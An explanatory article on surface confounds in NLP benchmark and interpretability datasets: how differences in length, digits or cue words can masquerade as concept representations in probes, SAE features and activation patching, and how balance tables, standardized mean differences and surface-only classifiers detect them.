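# Residual confounds and surface-feature balance in NLP benchmark datasets

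## What is a surface confound, and why does it matter for interpretability?

Interpretability research studies which internal parts of a trained neural network carry which information, and which of them shape the output. Much of this research on language models compares two classes of text. Researchers feed a model true and false statements, or moral and neutral phrases, record its internal activity on each, and look for differences. They then name the difference they find after the property they used to sort the texts. A surface confound is a difference in form between the two classes, such as length or the presence of a certain word, that could have produced the same result on its own.

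Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 prompts that call for reasoning and 1,000 that do not, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart using only a model's internal activity. The probe is right 87.8% of the time on new prompts of the same kind, and the researcher concludes that the model represents reasoning. But the reasoning prompts came mostly from mathematics exercises and the others from trivia quizzes, so 900 of the reasoning prompts contain a digit or the word "therefore", compared with 145 of the others. Someone without access to the model could use that rule to classify 900 reasoning prompts and 855 of the others correctly, which is 1,755 out of 2,000, or 87.8%. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether this same score is high or low, and what it should be compared to.

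### Three readings of one score

The score has at least three explanations. The probe may rely on information in the model's activity about whether a prompt calls for reasoning, it may rely only on digits and the word "therefore", or it may rely on both. The original collection can't distinguish these explanations because the need for reasoning and the surface cues nearly always occur together in it. A researcher can distinguish them by writing new prompts in which one occurs without the other.

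| New prompt | Concept reading predicts | Cue reading predicts | Mixed reading predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with the cue: "A train covers 60 km in 40 minutes. How far does it get in 2 hours?" | reasoning | reasoning | reasoning |
| Reasoning without the cue: "Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Carl. Who is the shortest?" | reasoning | not reasoning | a weaker score, on either side of the line |
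| The cue without reasoning: "Who won the World Cup in 1998?" | not reasoning | reasoning | a middling score, on either side of the line |
| Neither: "Who wrote Hamlet?" | not reasoning | not reasoning | not reasoning |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the concept reading from the cue reading. On a test set of only those two kinds of prompt, the concept reading predicts about the same accuracy as before, while the cue reading predicts accuracy close to zero, far below chance, because the cue now always points to the wrong class.

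*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tests whether the language model RoBERTa learns a surface rule or a grammatical one when its training data fits both. In one training set, every sentence whose main verb ends in "-ing" also has "the" before "a", so a model could learn either rule. The two rules give different answers on the test sentences, and the model is scored from −1 (always follows the surface rule) to 1 (always follows the grammatical one). Versions of RoBERTa with little pretraining could represent the grammatical property well but still followed the surface rule. The study retrained the whole model, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged, but the same caution applies to probes because a network can contain information that a classifier on top of it does not use.

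In practice, results are often mixed. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict what capabilities a user's query requires, and compared them with a classifier based only on which words occur in the query. On the main test, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.0% and the word-based classifier 83.3%. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the probes fell to 60.5% and the classifier to 38.6%. The probes still did better than the classifier, which suggests that they use more than vocabulary. Their 34-point drop suggests that vocabulary helped them on the main test, though queries written to mislead may also be harder for other reasons.

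### Surface features, confounds and what remains of them

A surface feature is a property of a text that a program can compute without understanding the text. Warstadt and colleagues used five: whether a sentence begins with "the", contains "the", has "the" before "a", exceeds a given length, or is in title case. A cue word is one whose presence helps predict the class of a text, such as "therefore". Researchers first documented cue words at scale in datasets for natural language inference. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A numeric token is one that contains a digit, as in a year, a quantity, or the number of an item in a list.

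A single numeric token can account for an entire result. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) considers probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. If the benchmark consists of easy questions about events before the model's training cutoff and questions about later events, then "the model answers correctly" and "the question is about the earlier period" are nearly the same label, and the correctness probe is in effect a detector of questions that mention 2025. To fix this, the paper adds obscure questions about the earlier period, which the model gets wrong even though they contain no late date.

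The year in this example is a confound, a feature that differs between the classes and could produce the result credited to the concept under study. Epidemiologists use the term too. In *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) trace confounding to an uncontrolled common cause of the exposure and the outcome. In a text dataset, the common cause is often the source of the texts. For example, a mathematics exercise both gets the label "reasoning" and contains digits because of its source.

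A residual confound is a difference between the classes that remains after someone has balanced or matched the dataset. Igelström and colleagues give two reasons why confounding can remain after adjustment, and both apply to text. The first is that nobody measured the confounding variable. The researcher in the example might discard prompts until digits are equally common in both classes but never check how often "therefore" appears in each. The second is that someone measured the variable poorly. If the researcher records only whether a prompt contains a digit, the classes can match on that measure even though each reasoning prompt contains six numbers and each trivia question contains only a single year.

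Real datasets show the same pattern. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared reasoning with recall, using math problems from MATH-500 and factual questions from PopQA, and found that token count alone predicted the class very strongly. An expanded dataset reduced the difference in length, but differences in vocabulary and subject matter remained. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes length as a "residual shortcut" in its own dataset of responses graded from cold to warm. The response at one end of the scale is longer than the one at the other in 79.5% of its response groups, by 7.7 words on average.

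### Equal classes can still differ in their features

Accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier assigns to the right class. Chance level is the accuracy that a classifier reaches with no information about the texts. With two classes of 1,000 texts each, it is 50%. With 400 reasoning prompts and 1,600 others, a classifier that always answers "not reasoning" is right 80% of the time, so a probe that scores 82% is only slightly better. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), a study of how models choose between "a" and "an", has classes in a ratio of about 1 to 4 and states that 50% is not the chance level there. One of its classifiers scored 51.74%, which is above 50% but below the entire range of scores that the study expected from chance.

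The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a classifier gives a random member of one class a higher score than a random member of the other, with a tie counting half. For the rule "a digit or 'therefore'", a random reasoning prompt scores higher than a random prompt from the other class with probability 0.900 × 0.855 = 0.7695. The two tie with probability 0.900 × 0.145 + 0.100 × 0.855 = 0.216. The AUC is therefore 0.7695 + 0.216/2, or about 0.88. Its chance level is 0.5 regardless of class sizes, which is the main argument for it in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. However, *Calibrating multiplex serology for Helicobacter pylori* cautions that the AUC can mislead when one class is very rare.

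Labels are balanced when the classes are the same size, which only fixes the chance level for accuracy. A surface feature is balanced when it has the same distribution in both classes. The constructed collection has perfectly balanced labels but badly unbalanced digits. A collection with classes of 400 and 1,600 prompts has unbalanced labels, but if 30% of the prompts in each class contain a digit, the presence of a digit carries no information about the class. Authors sometimes call a dataset "balanced" when they mean only the labels. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained linear probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples and found that the probes often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious correlations, meaning features that predict the concept without being causally necessary for it.

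### How the confound enters a finding

A probe is usually a linear classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers the model computes at each token and layer. The researcher saves the hidden state h at one layer and position for every prompt, then trains the probe to find a direction w such that w·h is high for one class and low for the other. The researcher reports the probe's score on held-out prompts and the direction itself, now called the "reasoning direction". The confound enters during training, because the probe can use any direction that separates the labels. Suppose that h = c·u + s·v + noise, where c is 1 for reasoning prompts and 0 otherwise, s is 1 for prompts with a digit and 0 otherwise, and u and v are the directions in which the model stores these two facts. If 80% of the reasoning prompts and 10% of the others contain a digit, the average hidden states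 of the classes are u + 0.8v and 0.1v. Their difference, the simplest choice of w, is u + 0.7v, so the "reasoning direction" includes most of the digit direction. Even if the model stored nothing about reasoning, so that u were zero, the probe would still predict the labels better than chance by detecting digits. Testing on the held-out prompts would not reveal this, because they have the same imbalance.

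A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is an SAE feature, and its weight at a given token is its activation. The SAE learns from unlabelled text, and the class labels are used only afterwards. The researcher runs texts from both classes through the model, records each feature's highest activation in each text, and ranks the features by how far apart the class averages are relative to the spread within the classes. The researcher then labels the top features "reasoning features". The confound enters through the ranking, because a feature that is active only on the word "therefore" will have a high maximum in many reasoning prompts and in hardly any of the others, even if the word occurs only once in each.

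Activation patching tests which components of a model cause its answer. It works best on a minimal pair, two texts that differ in only a few tokens, chosen to change one property. The researcher runs the model on the first text and saves the activity of its components, then runs it on the second text and records the answer. They then run the second text again, replacing one component's activity with the saved value. If the answer moves toward the model's answer to the first text, the researcher attributes the property to that component. The choice of texts can introduce a confound. If the text that calls for reasoning also contains "therefore" and the other does not, a component that represents only the word can move the answer and be wrongly credited with reasoning.

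### A correct measurement under a wrong name

Confounds affect every field that compares groups, but in interpretability they can make researchers misidentify what they have found. In a drug trial, researchers know which drug they are testing, and a confound distorts their estimate of its effect. In interpretability, the finding is a claim about what something inside the model represents. Researchers cannot tell that a direction in a hidden state represents reasoning by inspecting it, so they infer this from the contrast between the classes. If the classes differ in two respects, that inference can be wrong even when the activations, the AUC and the effect of the patch are all correct.

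In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show that the results of patching depend on which two prompts are contrasted. In their example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the original prompt locates the parts that store the prompt's language. They write that a positive result means one has found activations that deal with the difference between the two prompts. That difference includes anything the researcher overlooked.

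SAE features and directions have the same weakness. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which people interpreted a direction inside the language model BERT from the texts that activated it most. Their interpretations of the same direction differed dramatically depending on which dataset the texts came from. *Open Problems* therefore treats every description of a component as a hypothesis, and says the field has commonly mistaken such hypotheses for conclusions.

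A feature can be given a name that is much too general. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looked for SAE features that separate the prompts on which the small language model GPT-2 fails from those on which it succeeds. The task was to complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The best feature separated the two groups by 2.93 standard deviations. This huge difference was measured correctly, but it was tied to prompts that contain the phrase "the keys". Among the 255 prompts without that phrase, the largest difference for any feature was about 1.40 standard deviations. This second figure is rough because only 19 failures remained in that subset, but it is enough to rule out the general name "failure feature" that the first figure might suggest.

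A causal test does not necessarily show whether a feature has been labeled correctly. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, point out that a feature that detects the word "wait" can rank near the top of a comparison between reasoning and other text. Amplifying that feature may make the model write "wait" more often, which will make its output look more like reasoning. They therefore use the comparison to find candidate features, then test each one on text that separates the word from the reasoning.

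How many explanations fit a component's effect on a model's answer depends on the prompts used to test it. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, start from prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which are about morality, call for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contain the word "morally". A component that changes the model's answer could respond to any of these. So they added prompt pairs of the same length and sentence form about prudence, manners, taste and evidence, and tested every pair with and without "morally". A component that responds to moral content should matter more on the moral pairs, whether or not the word is present. If it responds to judgments of every kind, it should matter as much when the prompt is about a rude remark. If it responds to the word, its special role should disappear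 when the word is removed.

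## How do researchers check whether classes match on a single feature?

Researchers use a surface audit to check whether two classes match. They list the surface features that could separate the classes, measure each feature in both, and report the size and uncertainty of every difference. Most of the statistics come from medicine, where researchers comparing treated with untreated patients have to check that the two groups were alike to begin with.

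Suppose the researcher with the reasoning prompts has discarded the most lopsided material, leaving 500 reasoning prompts and 500 others. A digit appears in 90 of the reasoning prompts (18%) and 60 of the others (12%). The gap is far smaller than it was, but the researcher still has to decide how to describe it.

### Choosing the features

An audit covers only the features that researchers thought to include. They usually check length in words and in tokens, digits, punctuation, negation ("not", "never") and hedges ("perhaps", "might"). They then check cue words that the task suggests, such as "morally" in a study of moral judgment or "wait" in a study of reasoning.

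In *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, Huang and Zhu (2023) screened ten datasets for seven kinds of feature: individual words, sentiment, tense, negation, named entities (including numbers), typos, and whether the two parts of an item share a content word. They measured how unevenly the labels fall among the texts that contain each feature. In MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither), the top five cues were "never", "no", "nothing", "any" and "anything", which could have been predicted. It would have been harder to guess the top five in SNLI, an older dataset for the same task ("sleeping", "no", "because", "friend" and "movie"), or those in the question-answering dataset QNLI, which included "dioxide" and "denver". A list of features written in advance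 would probably have missed "friend", so it makes sense to also count every word in the dataset.

Some interpretability studies classify single tokens instead of whole texts, so they need to check different features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which trains probes to predict a token's dictionary category, checks the token's frequency in a separate set of text, its length in characters, whether it begins with a space, and whether it consists of lowercase letters, capitals, digits, punctuation or something else. It also checks the norm (length) of the vector that the model stores for the token. A program can't compute this norm from the text alone, but the norm could still separate the classes without reflecting their meaning.

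### Measuring the size of a difference

The simplest measure for a yes/no feature is the difference in proportions, p₁ − p₂. In this example, it is 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. Its standard error is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the class sizes. The standard error here is 0.0225, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.4 percentage points.

Percentage points can't be compared with words or tokens, so researchers convert each difference to a common scale. The standardized mean difference (SMD) divides the difference between the class means by the pooled standard deviation:

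SMD = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

For a yes/no feature, each class's mean is its proportion p, and its variance s² is p(1 − p). The digit example gives 0.06 / √((0.18 × 0.82 + 0.12 × 0.88)/2) = 0.06 / 0.356, or about 0.17, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.29.

For features with several unordered categories, such as the topic of a prompt, researchers use Cramér's V, which they calculate from a table that counts the texts in each class and category. They compute χ², the sum over all cells of (observed − expected)²/expected, where the expected counts are those that would occur if category and class were unrelated. With two classes and N texts, V = √(χ²/N). It runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (the category determines the class). As a check on the arithmetic, if digits were unrelated to class, each class would have 75 texts with a digit and 425 without. The observed counts each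 differ from these by 15, so χ² is 2 × 15²/75 + 2 × 15²/425 = 7.06, and V is √(7.06/1,000), or about 0.084.

A balance table collects these results, with one row per feature. The table below is for the example, and its figures are also invented, except for the digit row.

| Feature | Reasoning | Other | Difference (95% interval) | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words, mean (SD) | 21.0 (6.0) | 20.8 (6.2) | 0.2 (−0.6 to 1.0) | 0.03 |
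| Length in tokens, mean (SD) | 28.4 (8.5) | 26.6 (8.1) | 1.8 (0.8 to 2.8) | 0.22 |
| Contains a digit | 18% | 12% | 6 points (1.6 to 10.4) | 0.17 |
| Contains a negation | 22% | 21% | 1 point (−4.1 to 6.1) | 0.02 |
| Contains "therefore" | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.6 points (−0.3 to 1.5) | 0.09 |

### Where to draw the line

Researchers conventionally call a feature balanced when its absolute SMD is below 0.10. The convention comes from medical studies that match patients on their estimated probability of treatment. Austin (2009), *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, is a standard reference on checking such matches. *The necessity of validity diagnostics when drawing causal inferences from observational data* applies the rule strictly and fails a comparison if even one feature reaches 0.10 after matching. By that rule, the prompts fail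 on digits and on length in tokens.

The cut-off is only a convention. *Early Parenting Program as Intervention Strategy for Emotional Distress in First-Time Mothers* notes that other researchers use 0.25 and that no consensus exists. The digit gap of 0.17 falls between the two cut-offs, so one author could report it as an imbalance and another as a successful match. If a table gives the value instead of just the word "balanced", readers can apply their own standard. No general cut-off can determine how much a gap of this size could distort a particular finding.

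The cut-off also doesn't carry over from one statistic to another. For a yes/no feature and two classes of equal size, V is about half the SMD, so V = 0.10 corresponds to an SMD of about 0.20. An author who applied 0.10 to both would call the digits unbalanced by SMD (0.17) but balanced by V (0.084), though both values come from the same 90 and 60 texts.

Two classes can have a low SMD on a feature and still differ in two ways. First, the SMD compares only averages. If every text in one class has 20 words, and half the texts in the other have 10 and half have 30, the SMD for length is zero although length reveals the class perfectly. *Early Parenting Program* therefore reports the ratio of the two variances next to each SMD, with 1 as the target. Second, the SMD can be small for a rare word that is much more common in one class. "Therefore" is four times as common in the reasoning prompts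 as in the others, yet its SMD is under 0.10 because hardly any prompt contains it. A classifier gains little from one such word, but a dataset can contain hundreds of them.

### Testing every word at once

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, developed a test for this situation. Instead of asking how common a word is in each class, they take all the occurrences of the word and ask how they divide among the labels. Their null hypothesis is that no single word carries any information about the label, so that with two equal classes half of a word's occurrences should fall in each. Whether real language could ever satisfy this is disputable, but it gives the test a fixed point to measure from. The test statistic is

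z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of occurrences, p is the share that falls under one label, and p₀ is the share expected under the null hypothesis. In the example, 150 texts contain a digit and 90 of them are reasoning prompts, so p = 0.60, p₀ = 0.50, and z = 0.10/0.0408, or about 2.45.

A dataset contains thousands of words, and some will look skewed by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of words tested. For SNLI, they divided a level of 0.01 by a vocabulary of 28,000, which gives about 0.00000036 per word and a one-sided critical z of about 4.96. SNLI has three labels, so p₀ was 1/3.

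Even at this strict level, Gardner and colleagues found that a very large number of words departed from the null hypothesis. Some were obvious, such as "nobody", which occurs almost only with the label "contradiction". But the words with the highest z for "neutral" were "for" and "to", and the highest for "entailment" was "there", with "near" in fifth place. These words are only slightly skewed, but they occur so often that chance is a poor explanation for the skew. Earlier studies ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which depends only on p when the labels are equally frequent. That ranking places "for" and "to" far down the list and puts words that occur once at the top, so researchers had to choose a minimum frequency by hand.

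To test whether models associate such words with labels, the team gave a model trained on SNLI single words on their own. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher on the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the same words in a sentence. The high-z groups can also include extreme cases like "nobody", so the result doesn't isolate the effect of slightly skewed words like "for".

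### Why a non-significant difference is not evidence of balance

The digits easily pass the corrected test, with a z of 2.45. Suppose the researcher then collects ten times as many prompts from the same sources and finds the same percentages, 18% and 12%.

| Texts per class | Texts with a digit | Share in the reasoning class | SMD | z | Above 4.96? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 60% | 0.17 | 2.45 | no |
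| 2,000 | 600 | 60% | 0.17 | 4.90 | no |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 60% | 0.17 | 7.75 | yes |

The digits are equally useful for guessing the class in the first and last rows. The value of z differs only because it grows with the square root of n.

The paper derives this pattern from a simple model of biased data collection, in which someone draws texts from an unbiased source but rejects a share r of those that have both the feature and one particular label, drawing again each time. Among texts with the feature, the other label's share then settles at 1/(2 − r). A share of 60% corresponds to r = 1/3, meaning that a third of the digit texts with the under-sampled label were rejected. Collecting more data the same way leaves the share at 60%, but the smallest share that the test can detect, 0.5 + z*/(2√n) with z* as the critical value, falls toward 50%. Gardner and colleagues saw the same effect in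 SNLI, where a random sample of 24% of the training data had many fewer flagged words than the full set.

Whether a feature passes also depends on how many others the researcher tests, even though the prompts stay the same. If digits were the only feature, the critical value at the 0.01 level would be 2.33, and digits would fail with just 500 texts per class. In an audit of 20 features, the critical value is 3.29, so digits would pass with 500 texts per class and fail with 2,000. If the audit tested 28,000 words as separate features, digits would pass at both sizes.

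A feature can therefore pass the test even when the classes differ greatly. With 150 texts containing digits and a critical value of 4.96, a split of 105 to 45 would still pass. Digits would then appear in 21% of one class and 9% of the other, an SMD of 0.34, which is well above even the lenient 0.25 cut-off. *Beyond Fixed Directions* had only 20 usable examples left after pairing reasoning and recall prompts of nearly identical token length. When ten texts are compared with ten, an ordinary t-test at the 5% level is significant only if the SMD is above about 0.94, so nearly any other feature would appear to match.

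Medical statisticians widely discourage this use of tests, but *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* examined 894 medical papers and found that hypothesis tests were the most common balance check among those that reported one. The review points out that matching discards data, so a difference can stop being significant just because the sample has shrunk. It also objects that the tests concern the populations behind the samples, whereas a confound acts through the sample that produced the estimate. *Optimal Caliper Width for Propensity Score Matching of Three Treatment Groups* also recommends the SMD because it describes the sample and does not depend on its size.

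The counts in these 1,000 prompts are exactly 90 and 60, and a probe trained on them can exploit that difference. The confidence interval is needed when a researcher makes a claim about the source of the prompts, for instance that the next batch will be balanced too. An interval that lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10 would support that claim. With 500 texts per class, an observed SMD of zero has an interval of about −0.12 to 0.12, so even a perfect match in a sample of this size can't establish balance in the source by that standard.

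Gardner's test is still useful for screening thousands of words, when there are too many SMDs to inspect individually. The words it flags deserve attention, but the SMD of any other word that researchers have reason to suspect still belongs in the table.

### Balance tables in recent interpretability papers

Some interpretability papers now include such tables. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". They patched in one component's activity from a second prompt, the donor, and measured how much the answer changed. They chose each donor from the ten prompts most similar to the original in how strongly the model preferred the correct answer and how much each layer contributed to it. This matches the prompts on the model's behavior but not on their text, so they checked three text features across 500 pairs,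 counting an SMD or a V below 0.10 as balanced.

| Feature | Statistic | Matched pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length in tokens | SMD | 0.041 | −0.033 |
| Type of relation (such as citizenship) | Cramér's V | 0.229 | 0.173 |
| Category of the answer (rough) | Cramér's V | 0.091 | 0.040 |

Length was balanced, but relation type had a Cramér's V of 0.229, more than twice the cut-off of 0.10. The imbalance is milder than that comparison suggests, because 0.10 is an unrealistic target for relation type. When a feature has K categories, two random samples from the same pool differ a little in every category by chance, which puts V near √((K − 1)/N). The prompts cover at least 22 relation types, and the table counts 1,000 labels (500 for the originals and 500 for the donors), so chance alone would give a V of about 0.14 or more. The table usefully includes a column for random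 pairs, where V is 0.173. The evidence of imbalance is the excess of 0.229 over 0.173, along with a p-value of 0.018.

Guo and colleagues then reweighted the pairs so that the relation types of originals and donors were independent of each other. The model's first feed-forward block still had the largest effect, and its score rose slightly from 0.181 to 0.197. The imbalance in relation type therefore doesn't explain its rank, at least for the combinations of relations that occur among the pairs, since reweighting can't test the others.

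In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models process rare and common tokens through different circuits, meaning different subsets of their components and connections. They sorted the vocabulary of the Pythia models into bands by frequency in the training data, then compared the bands on length in characters, capitalization, and whether the token is a whole word or a fragment. Rare tokens tended to be longer and more often capitalized, so an apparent rare-token circuit could have been a circuit for long words or for names.

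Bayat Makou and colleagues dealt with fragments by keeping only tokens that begin with a space and consist of unaccented Latin letters, which reduced the pool from 50,063 tokens to 26,863. They then removed capitalized tokens and sampled the bands so that all had the same number of tokens at each length. This matching is stricter than requiring an SMD below 0.10, since it equalizes the whole distribution of lengths and not just the mean. Four bands kept 703 tokens each. Removing capitalized tokens shrank the rarest of the five main bands from 935 tokens to 97, too few to match, so the researchers left it out of the main analysis and examined it separately without length matching.

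In a second task, the models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The curtains near the scaffold". The team again matched noun length across three frequency bands, but assigned each noun to a band by the frequency of its singular form. The team reports as a limitation that the plurals are typically about one band rarer. Frequency, the property under study, was therefore controlled imprecisely.

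A balance table is more informative if it also shows how much data the matching removed. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) gives the standardized mean difference (SMD) for token count before and after matching, next to the number of responses that remained. Readers can then tell whether achieving a low SMD meant discarding most of the data.

### Matching in words does not match tokens

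In the invented table, the two classes have nearly the same length in words (SMD 0.03) but clearly different lengths in tokens (SMD 0.22). This is common because the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, keeps frequent words whole and breaks up rarer words, names and long numbers. Two 20-word prompts can differ by several tokens if one contains quantities or unusual names. A model receives only the tokens, and their number determines the position of each part of the text, so token length is the measure to match when a study compares internal activity.

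Bayat Makou and colleagues ran into this when they needed nouns whose singular and plural were each a single token. Of 3,060 common nouns that were single tokens in the singular, only 848 had a single-token plural. If a researcher compared singular with plural nouns, one word per text, the classes would match in word count but differ in token count for most of the nouns. A space before a word can also change its token. Pythia's vocabulary has separate tokens for "the" with and without a preceding space, so a word at the very start of a text can have a different token from the same word later on.

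Tokenizers also differ between models, so a token count is meaningful only if the author names the tokenizer. The length SMD of 0.041 in *Beyond Importance* is for the GPT-2 pairs, and the paper's other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has its own pairs and tokenizer. *RoutePrism* (2026), which studies how the assembly of an AI agent's memory affects its answers, reports that its paired prompts have exactly equal length under the o200k_base tokenizer. It equalized the lengths by adding neutral filler to the memory section only, leaving the question and evidence unchanged.

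Prompts of equal total length can still differ in where the question starts. In a further check on 252 answers, *RoutePrism* therefore matched both the total length and the token at which the question begins, and the difference in the agent's responses remained.

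## What can a classifier that sees only surface features reveal?

Two classes can match on every row of a balance table and still be easy to tell apart, because many small differences add up. Suppose reasoning prompts differ from the others on k features, each with an SMD of 0.09, just inside the usual cut-off. A classifier can sum the features, with signs chosen so that a higher total indicates a reasoning prompt. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the gap between the class means grows with k, but the spread within each class grows only with √k, so the total has an SMD of 0.09√k. The AUC is then Φ(0.09√k/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One feature gives an AUC of 0.53, 25 give 0.62, and 100 give 0.74. Real features overlap, so each additional one usually contributes less, but a dataset's vocabulary contains thousands of them.

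A surface-only classifier measures how much the classes differ across surface features combined. Researchers train it on surface features, or on only part of each input, without access to the model under study. They score it on held-out texts, because a classifier with many features can always find patterns in its training data. If it predicts the class well, a probe could predict the class from the same cues.

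### Guessing the label from half of the input

The best-known early examples date from 2018 and concern natural language inference. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis and is labeled with the relation between them (entailment, contradiction or neutral). A classifier given only the hypothesis should therefore do little better than always predicting the most common label.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the single words and adjacent word pairs in the hypotheses. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while the most common label accounts for 34.3%. On MultiNLI (also known as MNLI), it scored 53.9% on texts from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on texts from other genres, while the most common label accounts for about 35%.

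The cues came from how people wrote the hypotheses. For SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For the true sentence, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For the sentence that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose. For the false one, they used "nobody" or "no", or said that someone in the photo was sleeping. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since the sample answers included "There are animals outdoors" and one about puppies running "to catch a stick".

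No single word explains much of the 67%. Each of the five words most typical of contradictions in SNLI occurred in at most 3.2% of them. Length also contributed, since the median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses had 7 or fewer.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. On six of them, the network did better than always guessing the most common label.

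| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | written by crowd workers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | written by crowd workers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | converted from another dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | paired automatically, labeled by people | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | generated automatically, labeled by people | 62.6% | 57.3% |
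| FN+ | converted from another dataset | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| ADD-1, SICK, MPE, DPR | various | same as the most common label | 42.4% to 85.3% |

The classifier succeeded for different reasons on different datasets. In SNLI, some words were strongly associated with one label. "Sleeping", for example, occurred 108 times in the data examined, 88% of them in contradictions. FN+ had few such words, but many of its non-entailed hypotheses were ungrammatical. Poliak and colleagues read samples of the classifier's correct answers and found that 88% of the hypotheses labelled entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those labelled not entailed. In SPR, the classifier could often use the hypothesis's meaning. It correctly labelled the hypothesis that experts were sentient as entailed and the hypothesis that a campaign was sentient as not entailed. Both judgments require some knowledge of the world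 but no premise.

SPR shows that a high hypothesis-only score doesn't always indicate a surface cue, because a neural network that reads only half of the input may be using the meaning of that half. To isolate surface cues, researchers have to restrict the classifier to surface features.

A high score also doesn't show that models given the whole input rely on the cues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their classifier had labeled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But a model that used only the same cues as their classifier would have failed nearly all of the hard items. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tests this objection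 by editing the context of items so that hypothesis-only models fail by design. Full models still got most, but not all, of these items right. The paper concludes that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that models might be ignoring the premise, not proof that they are.

### An audit with six features

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, kept their classifier deliberately simple. Their main subject was TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. In its binary version, released in 2025, each question has one correct and one incorrect answer. For a question about eating watermelon seeds, one answer says that the seeds pass through the digestive system and the other says that watermelons grow in the stomach. The dataset has 790 such pairs, or 1,580 answers. The classifier saw each answer on its own, without the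 question, and only as six numbers:

- whether the answer opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains, from a list of 14 words such as "no", "not" and "cannot"
- the rate of hedges such as "might" and "probably"
- the number of words
- the average length of its tokens
- the type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct words divided by the number of all words

They standardized each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fitted a logistic regression. This method gives each feature a weight w and estimates the probability that an answer is correct as 1/(1 + e^−s), where s = b + w₁z₁ + … + w₆z₆, the z's are the standardized features and b is a constant. The weights show which features drive the prediction. The classifier cannot represent what an answer means.

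To test the classifier on new answers, they used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts, trained on four, scored the fifth, and repeated this until every answer had been scored once. They kept both answers to a question in the same part because such answers tend to share words and length. Splitting a pair would have let the classifier train on an answer similar to one it was about to score.

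Finally, they used a permutation test to find out what scores chance would produce. Each run randomly swapped or kept the labels of the two answers to each question, then repeated the whole cross-validation. This kept the texts and the pairing intact but broke any link between surface features and truth. They did 10,000 runs and calculated p as (1 + the number of random runs that scored at least as high as the real one) / 10,001.

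On TruthfulQA, the classifier reached an accuracy of 0.689 and an AUC of 0.715. The 10,000 random runs averaged 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017. None of them matched the real score, so p was 0.0001, the lowest value the test can give.

Most of the signal came from negation. The word "no" appeared in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" appeared in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. When Namjoo and colleagues removed both negation features, the AUC fell sharply to 0.592 but stayed above chance, so a dataset balanced only on negation would still have some leakage. Because the questions are about misconceptions, a denial is often the right answer, so negation may partly be part of the task.

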